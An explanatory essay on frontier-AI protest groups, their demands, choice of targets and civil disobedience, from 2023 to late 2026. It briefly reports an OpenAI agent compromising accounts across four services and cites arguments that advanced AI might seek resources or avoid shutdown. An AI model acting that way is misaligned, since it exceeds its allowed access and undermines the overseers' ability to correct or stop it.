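# Protest tactics against frontier AI: choice of targets, reasons given and civil disobedience

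## The groups, their demands and the kinds of protest

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. People who want companies to slow or stop this work have held rallies, marches, hunger strikes and blockades. The protests began in May 2023. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 technology leaders and experts had signed an open letter asking companies to pause (Morgan, 2026). Five groups stand out among the organisers: PauseAI, Stop AI, Pull the Plug, Stop the AI Race and Ban RSI. All five are alarmed about where the technology is heading, but they disagree about how much of it to stop, whom to pressure and whether to break the law.

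### What the protesters fear

Most of the groups fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. Ban RSI's campaign page *Sacramento rally, Monday, Dec 7* (2026) argues that nobody knows how to reliably control or steer advanced AI, and that the systems are gaining power faster than anyone is learning to make them safe. On this view, a system could be dangerous without being hostile, because acquiring resources or avoiding a shutdown may help it achieve whatever goal it has. PauseAI (2023) argued that competition increases the danger because companies in a race put their effort into capabilities and cut back on safety.

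PauseAI said in a 2023 press release that half of AI researchers put the chance that superhuman AI ends humanity at 10% or more. That figure measures opinion, and experts disagree widely. The companies share some of the worry. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warned investors before its 2026 stock market debut that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). Protesters also point to a 2026 incident, described in TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts across four services. The incident is decent evidence that companies don't fully control their agents, though the harm was far short of extinction. Some people protest mainly for other reasons, such as surveillance, autonomous weapons, job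 losses or the resources that data centres consume.

By late 2026, much of the fear was about recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train more powerful AI systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines RSI as a system making itself meaningfully more capable and then using the improved version to make further improvements. If each round of this loop also takes less time than the last, people have less and less chance to notice a problem and fix it.

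AI already helps to build AI, so any ban on RSI has to specify how much of that help to allow. In June 2026, TechSpot reported, Anthropic said that Claude could run a well-defined experiment as well as a skilled researcher, but that people were still better at choosing which experiment to run. The Ban RSI campaign would let companies keep using current models for AI research but not stronger ones. Stronger models would need safeguards against being used this way, much like the existing safeguards against hacking, and testers would try to break them. The campaign would exempt safety research that clearly doesn't make AI more powerful. It expects AI progress under such a ban to continue at the present pace rather than accelerate, and says that a full coordinated pause would be better still.

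A different demand is for a conditional pause, in which a company publicly promises to stop developing stronger models if every other major developer credibly does the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that AI leaders increasingly agree that a slowdown may become necessary, but none thinks it can risk slowing down alone. The condition responds to this problem. A company that makes the promise gives up little if the others carry on, because it has to stop only when they do. But the promise can't start a pause by itself. Even if every chief executive made it, they could all carry on without breaking it, so somebody would still have to set a date and check that the others had complied.

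### Who the groups are

PauseAI's *About Us* traces the group's start to Utrecht in May 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, put his job on hold over the risks of AI. PauseAI has since become a network of national chapters. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* quotes PauseAI as saying that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Morgan gives much the same account from Reichstadter's side, adding that the two men met through PauseAI and bonded over civil resistance.

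The newer groups have narrower or looser aims. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, organises Stop the AI Race, whose central demand is the conditional pause. The writer Robin Sloan joined one of its marches because the demand was concrete and companies could conceivably meet it, and says he would not have joined a march against AI in general. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi also announced a march to ask San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. The British group Pull the Plug makes the much broader demand that ordinary people have a say in how AI affects their lives. Ban RSI appeared in November 2026 with a rally that its organisers had put together in a couple of days, according to *The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026).

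| Group | Founders or public faces | Demand | Attitude to lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (Utrecht, May 2023) | Joep Meindertsma, founder | A temporary halt to training the most powerful general models, until developers can show that they are safe | Forbids it, and violence, in its code of conduct |
| Stop AI (California, 2024) | Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, founders; both had left by the end of 2025 | A permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses people at most cognitive tasks | Practises it without violence, chiefly by blocking doors |
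| Pull the Plug (UK, active by February 2026) | Roger Hallam of the climate group Extinction Rebellion announced its launch | A public say over AI; state controls in place of company self-regulation | Organises marches, some with Extinction Rebellion, whose members have broken the law |
| Stop the AI Race (San Francisco, 2026) | Michaël Trazzi, organiser | Chiefly a conditional pause from every major lab | Advertises its March 2026 march as "peaceful, nonviolent" |
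| Ban RSI (California, November 2026) | Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, and the AI professor David Krueger, speakers | No use of AI stronger than today's for AI research | Calls people to rallies |

ControlAI, another well-known campaign, lobbies legislators and does not organise demonstrations.

PauseAI's supporters object to the label "anti-AI". After Transformer published its guide in November 2025, one of them commented, "Pause AI is not anti-AI, we are anti-AGI". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks.) Another said that most people in PauseAI think of themselves as techno-optimists, and Transformer amended the text to make clear that not all of the groups oppose all AI. In a later essay arguing for a mass movement, PauseAI responds to the objection that such a movement might turn anti-AI and do net harm, saying that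 it built much of its structure to prevent this.

Coalitions make the "anti-AI" label harder to avoid. Morgan reports that a London march in February 2026, co-organised by PauseAI's British chapter, was advertised beforehand as the country's "first-ever anti-AI march". Before a San Francisco march that July, Trazzi shared the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that about half the participants came from "random anti-data-center-type groups".

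### Venue, addressee and audience

Onlookers often can't tell much from a protest's location about what the protesters want and from whom. The venue is where the protest takes place, the addressee is the person or body the protesters ask to act, and the audience is everyone they hope will see or hear about it, including passers-by, reporters, voters and the company's own staff.

Protesters can gather at a company's office but direct their main demand at governments, as PauseAI did in Brussels on 23 May 2023. Five people stood outside Microsoft's lobbying office during a company event on AI, one with a placard reading "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable", according to *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels* (Volpicelli, 2023). PauseAI wanted governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development. It reasoned that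 companies would not give up their competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to impose a pause. It also thought that no country wanted to pause first, so countries had to meet.

So why go to Microsoft? PauseAI cited the company's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, and added that Microsoft was well placed to support a pause itself, which made it a second, lesser addressee. The audience was mostly elsewhere. Five people on a pavement reach almost nobody directly, but PauseAI had written a press release in Dutch and English, and Politico ran a story the next day. (PauseAI calls Brussels its first public action. Its own list of past protests, though, has entries for Google DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco a few days earlier.)

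Protests differ in whom they address, and some address more than one group. In October 2026 activists rallied at OpenAI's headquarters to ask Congress for regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). At a protest outside the same company in May 2024, one sign was aimed at employees: "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience", KQED reported. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, Raemon (2026) wrote that the primary request was a government ban "and/or" a voluntary stop by the labs.

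Organisers can misjudge their audience even when their demand is clear. At that November rally, some signs had messages such as "What did METR see?" (METR evaluates AI models), which few passers-by could have understood. Tadepalli complained that the event would look like a family squabble to a reporter. An Anthropic employee might well have found the same sign pointed. Whether such signs were a mistake depends on whether the rally was meant for Anthropic's staff or for the public, and the organisers seem to have wanted to reach both.

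### Telling the tactics apart

Three questions separate the main tactics: whether the act is legal, whether it obstructs anyone, and who bears the cost.

| Tactic | Legal? | Does it obstruct anyone? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful mass pressure: marches, rallies, petitions and lobbying that rely on numbers | Yes | Little, beyond the traffic that a march holds up | Participants, in time and effort |
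| Street theatre: a staged public scene, such as a mock trial, that carries an argument | Usually | Usually not | Performers, in time and perhaps in ridicule |
| Hunger strike: a public refusal of food until a demand succeeds or the striker stops | Usually | No | The striker, in health |
| Civil disobedience: open, nonviolent and deliberate lawbreaking for a political or moral end | No | Often; always in a blockade, which physically closes an entrance or road | Protesters, through arrest and trial, and anyone whose way they block |
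| Violence: injuring people or threatening to | No | It goes beyond obstruction | The victims |

PauseAI's British chapter is an example of lawful mass pressure, much of which happens indoors. In the year to June 2026, the chapter held two conferences, gathered the signatures of 63 UK politicians for an open letter, arranged a conference in the European Parliament and co-organised a march, according to *One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026).

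The categories overlap a little. Civil disobedience need not obstruct anyone. In 2025, two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed slogans in chalk on the windows of Meta's New York office, and the main effect was that Meta had to clean them. One event can also combine several tactics, such as a peaceful rally and a blockade. On 19 November 2026, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic. By mid-afternoon, when most had gone home, police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the front doors. Pho reported that one of them was Reichstadter.

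PauseAI and Stop AI both publicly reject violence. In November 2025, Stop AI expelled Kirchner. According to the group's leader, Kirchner had hit him during a dispute over money and said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". A member warned the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack followed.

### The main protests, May 2023 to December 2026

Protests were held at company offices from the first week, and government summits drew most of the coordinated international protests up to early 2025. Crowds have grown unevenly but remain small.

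- **19–22 May 2023:** Google DeepMind, London; PauseAI advertises the protest as lawful.
- **20 May 2023:** OpenAI, San Francisco, according to PauseAI's list of past protests.
- **23 May 2023:** Five people at Microsoft, Brussels.
- **21 October 2023:** An international PauseAI protest, with separate requests to companies and summit invitees in the announcement, *TOMORROW*.
- **1 November 2023:** Bletchley Park, England, at the first AI Safety Summit.
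- **12 February 2024:** OpenAI, San Francisco.
- **13 May 2024:** Thirteen countries, a week before the Seoul summit, in TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024).
- **February 2025:** PauseAI protests in several countries around the French AI summit; police arrest three Stop AI protesters for blocking OpenAI's doors.
- **June 2025:** Google DeepMind, London, over what PauseAI calls broken safety commitments.
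- **September 2025:** Hunger strikes by Reichstadter at Anthropic, for 30 days, and by Trazzi at Google DeepMind.
- **December 2025:** Amsterdam, where PauseAI presses the Dutch government and the chip-equipment maker ASML.
- **28 February 2026:** More than 300 people march in London past OpenAI, Google and Meta, by the count of PauseAI (2026).
- **21 March 2026:** Nearly 200 people join Stop the AI Race in San Francisco, according to Futurism.
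- **11 July 2026:** A San Francisco march on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups.
- **17 September 2026:** About two dozen people outside a San Francisco technology conference, in Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- **About 20 October 2026:** "Freeze AI Now", a nationwide US protest with a rally at OpenAI.
- **19 November 2026:** More than 100 people at Anthropic on the day its shares begin trading, with about four arrests, in KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).
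- **21 November 2026:** A PauseAI rally of around 1,000, its largest yet, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.
- **23 November 2026:** Elliot Callender, 22, starts posting daily updates from a hunger strike at Anthropic, in Davis (2026), in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*; he is still fasting on 2 December.
- **5 December 2026:** Hundreds march to Downing Street in London with Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug; police report no arrests by mid-afternoon, Mills writes.
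- **7 December 2026:** The date that Ban RSI set for a rally at the California State Capitol in Sacramento.

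## The case for pressing governments and summits

PauseAI's case for protesting at summits builds on the argument it made in Brussels, that companies and countries are in races which none of them wants to leave first. PauseAI infers that only an international agreement can hold everyone back at once. Countries would have to meet to negotiate such a treaty, so PauseAI concludes that the "only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit."

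PauseAI offers two treaties as models. Countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and the layer has slowly begun to recover. They banned or restricted long-lasting poisons such as DDT, which wind and water carry across borders, under the Stockholm Convention of 2001. In both cases, governments accepted limits on profitable products because no country could protect itself alone.

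These examples are good evidence that treaties can restrain an industry, but it's less clear that they could restrain the AI industry. Manufacturers could replace the ozone-destroying chemicals with others, and countries inside the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries outside it, which made joining attractive. A company that gives up building a stronger AI model has nothing equivalent to sell instead. The Stockholm Convention is also an awkward model because the United States signed it in 2001 but had not ratified it more than two decades later. An AI treaty that the United States didn't ratify would leave out OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

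PauseAI also gives too little support for its step from calling for a treaty to calling for a summit. Two governments can strike a deal by themselves, and the Montreal Protocol came out of years of United Nations talks meant to produce binding rules. None of the AI summits had that purpose, so getting leaders to attend was not enough. Someone also had to persuade them to turn a conference into a treaty negotiation.

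### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Before the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England, PauseAI and its partners called protests for 21 October 2023 in seven cities in six countries. The London protesters were to meet in Parliament Square. The organisers asked policymakers to regulate AI models before training starts, reasoning that a new capability is very hard to contain once it exists. They asked companies to support a pause in principle, and the summit's guests to put safety ahead of economic growth. PauseAI billed the day as the largest AI safety protest to date, but earlier protests had been small, such as one by five people outside Microsoft in Brussels five months before.

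The summit itself was small, with about 100 invited guests. All 28 countries present signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which they acknowledged risks from AI, including problems in keeping it aligned with what people intend. They didn't agree to limit anything. The process did lead to a scientific panel, which went on to write an International AI Safety Report, and to further summits. PauseAI's main goal until then had been to convince one government to hold such a summit, and Britain announced this one within weeks of the first protest. (The timing alone is no evidence that the protest had anything to do with it.)

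The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was first planned as a "virtual mini summit", and some ministers did not plan to attend. PauseAI organised protests on 13 May to change their minds. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) lists 14 cities, including New York, London, Sydney and São Paulo. The protesters wanted a global halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's flagship. They also wanted the summit to set up an international AI safety agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. On the day of the protests, OpenAI released GPT-4o, a faster and more capable successor to GPT-4.

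The Seoul summit produced more documents than Bletchley but no pause, agency or treaty talks. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, but not China, agreed to a declaration on international cooperation, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. Ministers from 27 countries signed a further statement. The most specific promises came from the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

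PauseAI's *Next International Protest* lists protests in 18 cities for the Paris summit of February 2025, from Paris and Melbourne to Kinshasa and N'Djaména. The protesters mainly asked delegates to make safety the focus of the meeting, though they still wanted treaties and international bodies to enforce them. France had renamed the meeting the AI Action Summit, and PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks, so the protesters were partly trying to preserve progress they thought they had already made.

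The result was worse than the campaigners had feared. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher who attended, described the summit in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The organisers put discussion of the International AI Safety Report in a back room. Groups that wanted to present new security threats or company safety plans had to hire hotel rooms around the city. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and JD Vance, the US vice-president, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the closing statement. The British government complained that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and didn't deal adequately with national security.

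Turnout at these protests is hard to establish because the announcements and DailyAI's report list cities but don't give headcounts, and a listed city could mean a handful of people. The spread of cities is evidence of an international network, but not of crowds large enough to worry a minister.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, divides them into three outcomes that companies are expected to achieve:

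- Companies identify and manage severe risks. Each one assesses its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains how it will stay below them and what it will do if a model crosses one.
- Companies hold themselves accountable, by giving named roles and enough resources to the people who carry out the promises.
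- Companies are open about their approach. They publish how they are keeping the promises and explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing risks. They may hold back details that would increase the danger or give away commercially sensitive information.

The signatories also undertook to publish a safety framework along these lines by the Paris summit. More companies joined later.

The companies' strongest promise, according to the UK government's announcement, was that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. This is probably the closest that any of the summits came to what the protesters wanted. Unlike a conditional pause, it commits a company to stopping when it judges its own model too dangerous, whatever its competitors are doing.

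But the company itself chooses the thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed one, and the document sets no penalty for getting either wrong. A company could set its thresholds so high that it never had to stop and still say it had kept its word.

Campaigners also had a recent reason for distrust. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. PauseAI says that companies ignored their earlier promises, which goes slightly further than the Politico report. When Computer Weekly asked about mandatory rules, the responsible British department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". PauseAI later accused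 Google of breaking those agreements.

### India and the case for leaving summits alone

At the next summit, in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, PauseAI campaigned online. Its *India AI Impact Summit 2026* asks supporters to sign a petition and to email policymakers, using a tool that covered 13 countries. There seems to have been no street protest against frontier AI in Delhi. Eight days after the summit closed, PauseAI's British chapter marched past company offices in London.

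PauseAI's demands had become more modest too. It asked for mandatory independent safety tests before companies deploy the most powerful systems, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments. Unlike the 2024 protesters, it did not ask the summit for a pause. Perhaps it thought delegates would find these requests easier to accept. It also warned that safety might disappear from the agenda.

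People with quite different worries had also lost patience. In *Global/India* (2026), Amnesty International complained that state protections for people were falling further behind the power of the AI industry with every summit. It wanted binding rules, including outright bans on technologies incompatible with human rights, and real ways for the public to take part.

Even before the India summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it was a mistake to keep trying to return the summits' focus to safety. He argued that a meeting covering extreme risks, economic growth, inclusion and present-day harms would set the supporters of each cause against one another and weaken the results for all of them. He preferred a narrower process on security risks, in which the United States and Britain would start by testing advanced models together and then bring in allies. Countries such as Singapore could act as intermediaries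 with China. He also thought the US government would accept this more readily, since it wouldn't involve regulating AI across the whole of society.

This seems right about how governments might reach an agreement, but it leaves protesters with less to do, because technical talks between officials have no opening day and get little press coverage. A summit at least gives campaigners a date and reporters looking for stories.

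### Who at a summit can say yes?

At a meeting of 28 countries, no country can agree to a treaty on behalf of the others. The host has the most influence because it chooses the agenda and the guests, and France used that influence to make safety less prominent. Delegates also arrive late in the process. In Paris, people were already discussing a leaked draft of the closing statement on the first morning. Protesters are probably more likely to change a government's position if they press ministers at home, well before a summit. The May 2024 protests took place in ministers' own countries, but only eight days before the Seoul summit opened.

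A meeting between the American and Chinese presidents comes much closer to including the right decision-makers. *Protest calls for AI treaty* (Middlebrook, 2026) reports that more than 100 people marched two miles across San Francisco on 14 November 2026 to ask Donald Trump and Xi Jinping for an AI treaty. The two presidents were about to meet in Shenzhen at a gathering of Asian and Pacific leaders. Stop the AI Race organised the march, and members of PauseAI and Stop AI joined. They carried a large papier-mâché handshake, with one hand in the colours of each flag. Thomas White, a volunteer, said that the aim was to end the "arms race dynamics" behind AI development. The march started at OpenAI's offices, although its demand was addressed to the two presidents.

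Five days later, Trump told the Shenzhen gathering that the United States opposed global AI rules, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two did agree that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they also discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. At an earlier summit in Washington that September, the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

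PauseAI can take some encouragement from this, because leaders who meet do reach agreements, and the two countries that matter most talked about AI repeatedly. But the talks did not produce a treaty. One of the leaders opposed the idea, and 100 people in San Francisco had no obvious way to make him face consequences for that.

### San Francisco City Hall

During 2026 some protesters turned to governments much nearer to the companies. Wynd Kaufmyn, one of Stop AI's lead organisers, said the group was shifting its attention from company executives to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall. "Really, they're the ones that need to stop those companies," she said in Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She hoped to win over the whole Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, starting with its president, Rafael Mandelman, whom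 she knew from her years as a college professor and labour organiser. An official who already knows a protester is easier to reach than a head of state, so Kaufmyn may well have been right to start with him.

In September Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, held a hunger strike at City Hall. The same month, Stop the AI Race called a march to demand the declaration of an AI emergency and a pause within the city. Its organisers argued that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had just called for government intervention and that the federal government had not responded. They planned to rally at OpenAI, walk to Anthropic and finish at City Hall, inviting AI company employees to join on the way.

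*Tuesday Morning Topline* (Barmann, 2026) reported two days beforehand that the march was set for Thursday 17 September, the last day of Dreamforce, a large technology conference. Torrez counted about two dozen protesters outside the conference that morning, presumably part of the same action. Far more people had marched with the group in March, but this time the organisers had given only a few days' notice. The city does not appear to have declared an emergency.

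California law allows a city to proclaim a local emergency when there is extreme peril to people or property within its borders, and then to issue orders to protect them. Officials can close workplaces quickly when they believe the danger is great enough, as San Francisco's health officer did for Covid-19 in March 2020. But a company would very likely challenge a city-wide pause on AI research by relying on SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, which overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

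Even if a San Francisco order survived in court, it would apply only within the city limits. Companies train their models in data centres elsewhere, and researchers can work from an office in the next town. A pause in the city would disrupt OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would be unlikely to stop either from building a stronger model.

City Hall also had reasons to refuse. San Francisco Office of the Mayor's *Mayor Lurie Announces HumanX AI Conference Coming To San Francisco* promoted the city as a global hub of the AI industry and cited OpenAI's expansion there as good news. The supervisors were more willing to criticise, but took only modest action. In early September they called on the healthcare provider Kaiser to limit its use of AI in mental health services (Gokhale, 2026, *San Francisco supervisors call on Kaiser to limit use of AI*). Protesters could realistically hope for a similar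 appeal to OpenAI and Anthropic. This would not be binding, but it would give the campaign an official endorsement to take to Sacramento or Washington.

### The Capitol in Sacramento

A state can do much more than a city. California's legislature can pass a moratorium with penalties, and the governor can sign it. These officials are known and fairly few, and they answer to voters in the state where several of the leading companies are based. On these grounds, Ban RSI chose a better target for its 7 December rally than the summit protesters or the City Hall marchers did.

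The rally was also well timed. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that a state senator introduced a package of bills that day to create a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, set safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) counted more than a dozen AI bills introduced on the first day of the session. One would place state evaluators inside large AI companies, and another would make developers criminally liable if their models escaped human control. Both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, supported new rules, though not necessarily a moratorium. In Common Dreams' *California Moves to Rein In Runaway AI Development 'While There's Still Time'* (2026), one state lawmaker argued that California "must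 lead in ensuring that humans remain in control of AI". Legislators must have drafted the bills before the rally, so its purpose was to help pass proposals like these rather than to introduce the idea.

Even so, a state moratorium faces the problem PauseAI started from. California can regulate research that companies do in California, but it has no power over a laboratory in London or Beijing. Companies could move some of the work to another state, and Congress could pass a law that overrides California's. If PauseAI is right that pausing first is too risky for anyone, a state is in an even worse position to do it than a country.

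Ban RSI disagrees with that premise. It would prefer its ban to be part of an international treaty, but it argues that everyone loses if everyone waits for someone else to move, so somebody has to take "moral leadership". It also questions how much the American lead is worth. By its account, a small startup needed only 12 hours to break into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, and could have stolen the company's research secrets. China could presumably do the same. Slower progress would give companies time to secure their systems.

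The security argument is a fairly good reply to the claim that a pause would give China the lead, since a lead that a rival can steal offers little protection. It's less convincing as a reason to think a ban in one place would bring safety. Chinese developers who could no longer copy new American advances could still use their own models to build better ones, and a California law would not stop them.

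## The case for pressing particular AI companies

A company can stop its own work without waiting for a law or a treaty. In July 2026, when AI leaders and their staff signed a letter asking Washington for a way to slow AI down, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky accused them of bad faith, writing, "They could just stop" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Protesters outside company offices also start from the fact that companies can stop, though most of them don't ask any company to stop alone.

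Campaigners give several reasons for choosing one company over another. Some concern the company's conduct. Campaigners said that Google had broken a promise and that Anthropic had gone furthest in using AI to build AI. Other reasons concern who might listen, such as a chief executive who already partly agrees or employees who have doubts. There are also practical reasons, since a crowd in San Francisco can walk between three companies' offices in an afternoon, and a stock market flotation attracts extra reporters. These practical advantages help a protest get noticed, but they don't give a company a reason to do what the protesters ask.

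### A broken promise at Google DeepMind

PauseAI's protest at Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June 2025 was about the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Google had signed at the Seoul summit. Google had promised to assess its models for severe risks and to be open about how it did so. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most advanced model at the time. According to PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, safety experts looked for a report on the testing and found none. About a month later Google published a model card, a short document on what a model can do and how its developer tested it. The card covered some internal tests and mentioned no outside ones. Google later added references to "external testers" without details, and refused to tell Fortune whether governments had taken part in the testing.

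PauseAI made three demands:

- Google should count a model as deployed once the public can use it.
- It should publish a timetable for the safety reports on all its future models.
- For each release, it should name the government agencies and independent testers involved and give the dates of their testing.

The first demand makes more sense in light of Google's explanation for the delay. Google had called the March version experimental and said it would publish a model card when the model became generally available, but the public could already use the experimental version. Under Google's definition, a company could let millions of people use a model before telling anyone how it had tested it.

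PauseAI overstated its complaint about lateness. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for a report on a particular model and let companies hold back some details, so they were not the pledge of "full transparency" that PauseAI described. Its complaint about governments is stronger, because signatories did promise to explain how outsiders, if any, take part in assessing risks, and Google would not answer a direct question about it.

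PauseAI accepted that the models of 2025 were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction. It argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are low, nobody will be able to hold them to account when the risks are high. This is a good reason to protest about a missing document, and Google could easily have met the demands. But they fell far short of the moratorium that PauseAI ultimately wants, because Google could have agreed to all three and kept building stronger models at the same speed.

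### Chief executives who have half agreed

In the announcement of its march on 21 March 2026, Stop The AI Race (2026) asked Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk to promise to pause if every other lab in the world did the same, with independent auditors checking that all had stopped. The march went from Amodei's company, Anthropic, to Altman's OpenAI and then to Musk's xAI. The organisers left out Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind because they thought he had already taken the first step.

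At the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that a pause would need international collaboration, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

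PauseAI cited Hassabis's answer as a precedent during the London march of February 2026, when marchers asked the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to say the same. Stop the AI Race also treated it as proof that "public pressure works", because Michaël Trazzi had asked Hassabis for this commitment while on hunger strike outside DeepMind in September 2025.

That second use is doubtful. Hassabis told Chang that he had already said publicly what he wanted, and that he had long dreamed of scientists collaborating as AGI approached. He had refused to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, partly because the whole world would have to stop, including China, and nobody could monitor it. A pause that begins only when everyone joins would meet that objection. So his reply at Davos may not have been a change of mind, and it was only one man's answer to a hypothetical question.

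The other executives had said less. Amodei told the Davos audience that a slower pace would be better for the world but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In announcing its summer march, Stop The AI Race (2026) recalled that he had also said he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. For OpenAI, the group pointed to the company's charter. The charter is a poor precedent because it commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first and start helping it, which would mean helping a rival build AGI. The group cited no comparable statement by Musk, and by July the organisers had replaced xAI with Google on the route.

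### What Anthropic had changed

Trazzi announced the March protest as a response to Anthropic, which had just dropped one of its commitments. From September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

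The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*).

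Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. Its tests had turned out to be ambiguous: the models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for the highest levels, such as security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to put in place. Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a list of safety goals, grade itself against them, and issue a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

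Stop the AI Race says that Anthropic "quietly" dropped its pledge. That's unfair, because Anthropic published a long explanation the same day, although the explanation never uses the word "pause". A more serious charge is that Anthropic broke its word, which many outsiders who follow the company closely believe, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, but people who relied on the pledge had reason to expect it to hold when it became inconvenient.

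The marchers asked for a conditional pause, which is a weaker demand than restoring the old pledge because it requires nothing of Anthropic until its rivals stop too. In doing so, they more or less accepted Anthropic's argument about acting alone. The new policy includes some commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following the same recommendations.

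In June 2026 Anthropic moved even closer to the protesters' demand. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" once its leading rivals had verifiably done the same and the systems to check this existed. It also undertook to research those systems. Robin Sloan, who marched in July, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that the statement kept the spirit of the demand despite the extra clauses. Trazzi objected that expecting to do something is different from committing to it.

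He's right about the wording, but the remaining difference is small. Anthropic's condition would be easier to meet than the March demand's in one respect, because it covers only developers at or near the frontier, not every lab in the world.

### Why promise to stop only if others do?

Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pause or carry on. Each cell of the table gives A's result first and B's second, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and for now only their ranking matters.

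| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A carries on** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

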